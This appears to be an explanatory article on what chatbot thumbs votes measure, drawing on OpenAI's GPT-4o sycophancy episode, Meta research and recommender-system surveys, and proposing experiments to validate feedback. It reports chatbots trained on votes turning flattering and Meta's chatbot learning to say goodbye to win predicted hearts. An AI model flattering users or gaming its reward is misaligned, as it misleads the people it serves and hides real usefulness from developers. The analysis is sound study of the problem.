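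User feedback other than thumbs votes also shaped GPT-4o. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post quoting a Wall Street Journal article of the same name, describes heavy use of pairwise comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. If users picked the more agreeable of two answers, those comparisons could have encouraged flattery too. The quoted passage does not connect the comparisons specifically to the April update.

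OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and in the A/B test users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this failure because its measures included thumbs votes. If training on votes makes a chatbot more flattering because flattery wins votes, users in an A/B test should give the new chatbot more thumbs up. That result would show that the training had increased thumbs up, but not whether votes were a good target.

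### OpenAI's turn to long-term usefulness

In its first post, OpenAI promised to change how it collected and used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI thus accepts the distinction between momentary affect and realised usefulness, but it does not explain in the post how it measures either.

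The only long-term measure OpenAI describes in the post is whether users come back each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people return to pleasant company as well as to useful tools, and an applicant whose cover letter got them the job may have no reason to return for months. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in the same post, writing that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

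A New York Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, reported that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success, and connected this strategy with harm to vulnerable users. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them. To do this, it would need to tell beneficial visits from other visits, which a count of returning users cannot do.

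### The case for training on votes

Developers still have good reasons to use votes. In traditional RLHF, paid annotators judge answers by researchers' guidelines, often for requests the annotators would never have made themselves. The Meta researchers argue that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. An annotator can judge whether advice on a cover letter looks sound, but only the applicant knows what they were trying to say about themselves. Annotators' labels also have hidden context, as the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels show.

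Votes are also cheap to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this could make it easier to get feedback from groups that existing datasets neglect, and to offer different models to different users. A developer would still have to look for those groups, because a reward model trained on everyone's votes together will mostly reflect the people who vote most.

Votes are also somewhat correlated with what users do later. Among new users of Meta AI, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of thumbs up on the first day was associated with 5 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, and the same rise in the share of thumbs down with 7 per cent lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. However, people who like chatbots may both vote generously and keep using them, so the votes need not reflect better answers.

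Thumbs votes are most trustworthy when the three readings agree. If one answer contains code that runs and another contains code that crashes, users will probably be more pleased with the first, choose it over the second and expect more from it. The first answer then gets the higher score whatever the weights are, provided they are the same for both answers. This supports OpenAI's remark that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A developer could reasonably trust votes to identify outright failures but distrust them for choosing between a frank answer and a kind one.

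The best defence of OpenAI's and Meta's approach is that neither company trained on votes alone. Other rewards can outweigh a flattering bias, depending on how much weight the developer gives them. Suppose a second reward model scores the blunt list 0.15 higher than the flattering answer, while the votes put the flattering answer ahead by 0.20, as with the first set of weights. If the votes have a weight of b in the combined score and the second model has a weight of 1 − b, the blunt list's lead is

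0.15 × (1 − b) − 0.20 × b = 0.15 − 0.35b.

The blunt list scores higher overall as long as the votes have less than about 43 per cent of the weight. If the second model scored it only 0.05 above the other answer, the limit would fall to 20 per cent. A weight that is safe for one kind of request may therefore be too high for a kind where the other rewards barely differ between answers.

The Meta researchers suggest a stricter rule for future work, under which a response would earn credit for predicted hearts only if it also had a high helpfulness score. They expect this to allow a goodbye when a conversation is ending and discourage one in reply to a greeting. The rule would help the applicant less if the helpfulness score came from annotators who judged the advice right after reading it, because they wouldn't know whether it improved the letter either.

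## How can a developer find out what its votes measure, and collect better ones?

A developer has to run an experiment to find out how many users vote by feeling, by choice or by expected usefulness. The developer would show different users different questions beside the thumbs, ask some of them about each of the three separately, and ask again once they have used the answer. No published study seems to have done all of this for thumbs votes on a chatbot, but several have tried parts of it.

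### Randomising the question

The developer first assigns each user at random to one of four versions of the rating prompt and keeps them on it. One group sees the usual thumbs with no question. The other three groups see the thumbs with "Did you enjoy reading this answer?", "Would you choose this answer over others you could get?" or "Do you expect this answer to do what you need?" If the bare thumbs get about the same votes as one of these questions, and different votes from the other two, users are probably already answering that question when they vote.

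This takes a lot of votes. To detect a difference between two positivity rates, p₁ and p₂, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

votes for each wording. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. For rates of 70 and 75 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250. If users vote on 1 per cent of answers, which is an assumed rate, the developer has to display about 125,000 answers for each wording and half a million for all four. Google's coding assistant, with its 200 or so votes in nine weeks, would need over two years to compare just two wordings.

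The developer will probably need more votes than this. Votes from the same user tend to be alike, so they contain less information than votes from different users. If everyone votes three times and a user's votes correlate at 0.2, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, which brings it to 1,750. Users who ignore the label also reduce its measured effect. If they halve the gap to 2.5 points, the developer needs about 5,100 votes for each wording to tell 70 from 72.5 per cent.

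Randomisation makes the groups alike before they see the question, but the question may affect who votes. Suppose two wordings each get 8 thumbs up per 1,000 displayed answers, while one gets 2 thumbs down and the other gets 4. Their positivity rates are 80 and 67 per cent. Perhaps the second wording changed nobody's vote and only prompted two more unhappy users to vote. The developer should compare votes per displayed answer as well as positivity rates.

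### Asking about each reading separately

Next, the developer asks a random subsample of users how they feel after reading the answer, whether they would choose it over another, and how likely they think it is to serve their purpose. To make the question about choice more realistic, the developer can show some users a second answer and let them keep only one.

Chatbot users can give different answers to questions like these. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. After each conversation, participants gave ratings from 0 to 100. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more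 likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but only 0.2 points more helpful, a difference that could easily be chance. The advantage in engagement also shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

Adding thumbs buttons to a trial like this would be a good test of whether votes measure affect. If warmth raised the positivity rate but not the helpfulness ratings, the votes would be measuring something closer to pleasure than to usefulness. Comparing Akbulut and colleagues' chatbots could not have tested this, because their average enjoyment and helpfulness scores moved together.

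The extra questions may change the votes. Someone who has just considered whether an answer will help may vote on that basis when they would otherwise have voted on impulse. Asking after the vote avoids this, but users may then adjust their replies to justify the vote. The developer can ask half the subsample before the vote and half after it, and compare both groups' votes with those of users who get no extra questions. It should also leave the questioned users' later votes out of the comparison between wordings, because those users may keep thinking about the questions.

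### Do the three questions measure different things?

Before using the replies to explain votes, the developer has to check that the replies measure three different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out the usual logic for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different way of measuring the same thing. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other things.

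One of their examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. Children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of those classmates' honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the scores depended mostly on the method and hardly at all on the traits. Perhaps the children gave high ratings to classmates they liked, which psychologists call a halo effect.

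A chatbot user who is pleased with an answer might likewise give it high scores for feeling, choice and expected usefulness without considering each one separately. The developer therefore needs a second way to measure each, such as the methods in the table.

| Reading | Question | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | How do you feel after reading this answer? | Tone of voice, or of the next message |
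| Decision utility | Would you choose this answer over another? | Which of two answers the user keeps |
| Forecast of usefulness | How likely is this answer to do what you need? | How much of a small bonus the user bets on its working |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Here, the first is that reported feeling should correlate clearly with tone. Second, it should correlate more strongly with tone than with the bet or the choice of which answer to keep. Third, it should correlate more strongly with tone than with the replies to the other two questions, even though those share its format. Fourth, the three readings should be related in much the same way whichever method the developer uses. Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences failed the third requirement, so a developer's questions may well fail it too.

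Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep this logic but object to using raw correlations, because random error weakens them. They recommend measuring each construct with several questions and correcting for that error. For a chatbot, this means putting even more questions to users who wanted a quick answer. They also allow comparing occasions instead of methods, for example by asking the same questions at the time of the vote and a week later. This suits expected usefulness better than momentary affect, because a user's feelings about an answer may change within a week even if the original measurement was accurate.

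### Asking again after the answer has been used

The follow-up should come when the user has probably acted on the answer, which may be minutes later for code and weeks later for a job application. A second overall rating would be a form of remembered utility, subject to the memory distortions Kahneman and colleagues described, so it is safer to ask first about facts, such as whether the user sent the application and got an interview. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked about actions taken on the chatbot's advice as well as mood and helpfulness.

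But an applicant may miss out on an interview for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's answer, such as the employer having already chosen someone. To learn whether blunt criticism works better than praise, the developer would have to randomly assign applicants to receive one or the other and compare what share of each group gets interviews.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar in the Google Health app. It randomly assigned people preparing for a medical appointment to an ordinary chatbot or to one that guided them through the preparation. Straight after the conversation, 73.8 per cent of the guided group felt prepared, against 57.0 per cent of the others. Two weeks later, 78.3 per cent of the guided group and 69.2 per cent of the others said the appointment had matched what the chatbot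 had led them to expect, but these percentages come from only 46 and 13 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

The study's 866 conversations produced 460 immediate surveys and 95 follow-ups, only 59 of them from people who had seen a clinician. At the same follow-up rate of 95 in 866, a developer who sends 1,000 follow-up questions gets about 110 replies. If 88 of these report success, the success rate is 80 per cent among those who replied. Among all 1,000 users, it could be anything from 8.8 per cent, if everyone else failed, to 97.8 per cent, if everyone else succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the developer can't narrow the range from the replies alone.

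*Living with AI Companions*, a 2026 survey of Character.AI users, kept more of its participants. After about a year, 439 of 1,182 people (37.1 per cent) returned, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who returns as well as what they report, but depends on assumptions about why people drop out. A developer can test such assumptions by sending extra reminders to a random group. If the reminders bring in people with worse results, those who never replied probably did worse too.

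A developer could use expert judgement instead of waiting. Tan and colleagues had three clinicians rate 272 of the conversations and found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the patients'. But the researchers tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so weaker ones may exist. The clinicians also didn't see what happened at the appointments.

Even a good follow-up can be hard to interpret. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), chatbot users were initially more willing to recommend their tool than a control group, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the gap was 0.32. As the title says, the chatbot helped people make progress, so the smaller gap may only mean that their enthusiasm had faded.

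*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports nearly the opposite problem. Of the patients who rated a medical chatbot, 84 per cent called it very helpful. Yet patients with access to it reported less smooth communication with their physicians, and less intention to follow the physicians' advice, than patients without it. The physicians thought patients with the chatbot communicated more clearly, although the paper treats their survey as exploratory. Because accounts of the outcome can differ in this way, a developer has to decide in advance whose to use.

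### Which reading best predicts the vote?

The developer can now predict each vote from the user's three replies, for example with a logistic regression:

log odds of a thumbs up = a + b₁ × feeling + b₂ × choice + b₃ × expected usefulness.

The developer can measure how much a reading adds by refitting the model without it and checking how much worse the predictions become on votes not used for fitting. The figures below are invented and use the same loss as a reward model, where lower is better.

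| Prediction based on | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Positivity rate alone (80 per cent) | 0.50 |
| All three replies | 0.38 |
| All except feeling | 0.39 |
| All except choice | 0.40 |
| All except expected usefulness | 0.45 |

Expected usefulness adds 0.07, choice 0.02 and feeling 0.01, for a total of 0.10. The three replies together improve the prediction by 0.12. The other 0.02 comes from information the replies share, so the developer can't credit it to any one reading. If pleasant answers are nearly always the useful ones, almost all the improvement will be shared. The study should therefore include many requests where the readings are likely to disagree, such as requests for criticism or for help with homework.

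These figures are not the weights that a reward model learns to give each factor. The regression could look much the same whether everyone votes mostly by usefulness and slightly by feeling or a few people vote entirely by feeling.

| If votes mainly follow | The developer should find |
|---|---|
| Momentary affect | Feeling adds most to the prediction, and a warmer tone wins votes even when expected usefulness stays the same |
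| Decision utility | Choice adds most, and users who are offered a swap keep the answers they gave a thumbs up |
| Forecast of usefulness | Expected usefulness adds most, and telling users that an answer contains an error loses votes even when they enjoyed reading it |
| None of the three | All three replies together predict votes hardly better than the positivity rate does |

In the last case, the developer should check whether users vote the same way when they see the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of items as an easy way to test this. If users often change their votes, the votes don't measure anything stable. If users vote consistently but the three replies don't predict their votes, the votes probably reflect something else, such as a wish to say thank you.

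Random error also limits how well any reply can predict a vote. If votes have a reliability of 0.5 and a question has a reliability of 0.8, a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only √0.4, or about 0.63, by the formula used for the Viola scores. A correlation of 0.5 would then be strong evidence for that reading.

Even if votes match how useful users expect an answer to be, they may not predict how useful it turns out to be, so the developer also has to compare them with the follow-up replies. The developer has to repeat this comparison for each new model, because a less honest chatbot can make the same users' forecasts less accurate.

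### Survey questions in recommender systems

Social networks and video sites have a similar problem with likes, and many now also ask users about individual posts. Facebook, for example, has asked whether a post was "worth your time". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and other organisations. Five of the seven platforms were using predictions of how users would answer such questions.

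Platforms usually show these questions to a random sample of users and posts, whereas a small group of active users gives most of the likes. A chatbot developer could likewise ask for votes on randomly chosen answers. Many people would still ignore the request, but the developer would know whom it had asked. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes surveys as valuable for reaching passive users, but reports very low engagement with its own weekly surveys.

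Clicks and likes outnumber replies by many orders of magnitude, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have replied. *USM* (2024) describes such a system for a video feed, built partly because a like or dislike doesn't show why the user gave it. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real replies. At that correlation, posts with predictions one standard deviation above the mean get real replies that average only a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean.

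Even weak predictions may be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" replies to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with users staying longer, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

Chatbots may be a harder case. A recommender system can exploit a flaw in the predictions only if someone has already written a post that the predictor overrates. A chatbot trained on predicted replies can learn to write whatever the predictor overrates, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye.

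The platforms also found that wording affects the replies. People often answered "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. Most posts easily qualified as "worth your time", so that question did not separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube dealt with a similar problem by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose its "good for the world" question because the replies matched other measures of misinformation. If a company tries many wordings and keeps the one that matches best, some of the match will be luck, so it will overstate the question's convergent validity. A developer should choose the wording with one set of users and test it on another.

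### What would better votes cost?

The developer can improve its votes without waiting for a full validation study, but each remedy has a price.

| Remedy | What it could improve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object and time in the question | Users judge the same thing | Few may read it |
| Ask again later | Users have seen the result | Few reply, and training has to wait |
| Show simulated outcomes before the rating | Raters need not guess what will happen | The simulation may be wrong |
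| Ask for a reason with the vote | A rude answer looks different from a wrong one | Fewer people finish, and some may not know their reason |
| Use votes to find faults, not as a reward | The chatbot is not trained to win votes | People have to check the answers |

A developer could ask a question such as "Has this answer solved your problem yet?", with "too early to say" as an option. The question is easy to display and would distinguish programmers who have run the code from those who have only read it. Training people to apply a standard has a larger effect than rewording the question, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found signs that the training tired their participants, and few chatbot users would agree to it.

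A delayed question works better for checking a reward model than for supplying all its labels. A few hundred replies about job applications would be too few to train on, but they could show that the answers the reward model scores highest lead to fewer interviews.

Simulation avoids the wait, as in Liang and colleagues' method, provided that the simulator does not rely on the chatbot's own claims.

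In the example of the blunt list sent to a hundred applicants, the developer could learn from reasons whether the forty who pressed thumbs down found the list too harsh or incorrect. The developer should also ask for reasons after a thumbs up, because "it was encouraging" and "I used it and it worked" are very different reasons to train on an answer.

A developer who uses votes only to find faults makes the fewest assumptions about what they mean. LinkedIn uses user reports this way, to decide which posts its human reviewers see first. Negative signals can be informative even when rare. Facebook found that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Yet when it added predicted dislikes to its ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 per cent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

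For a chatbot, a reviewer would read each answer with a thumbs down and decide whether the user's complaint was justified before anyone changed the model. At five minutes each, 2,000 answers would take about 170 hours. The reviewer should also read a random sample of other answers, since users who believe something false often press thumbs up. The developer should not give its staff a target for reducing thumbs down, because they could meet it by making the chatbot less willing to criticise a bad cover letter.
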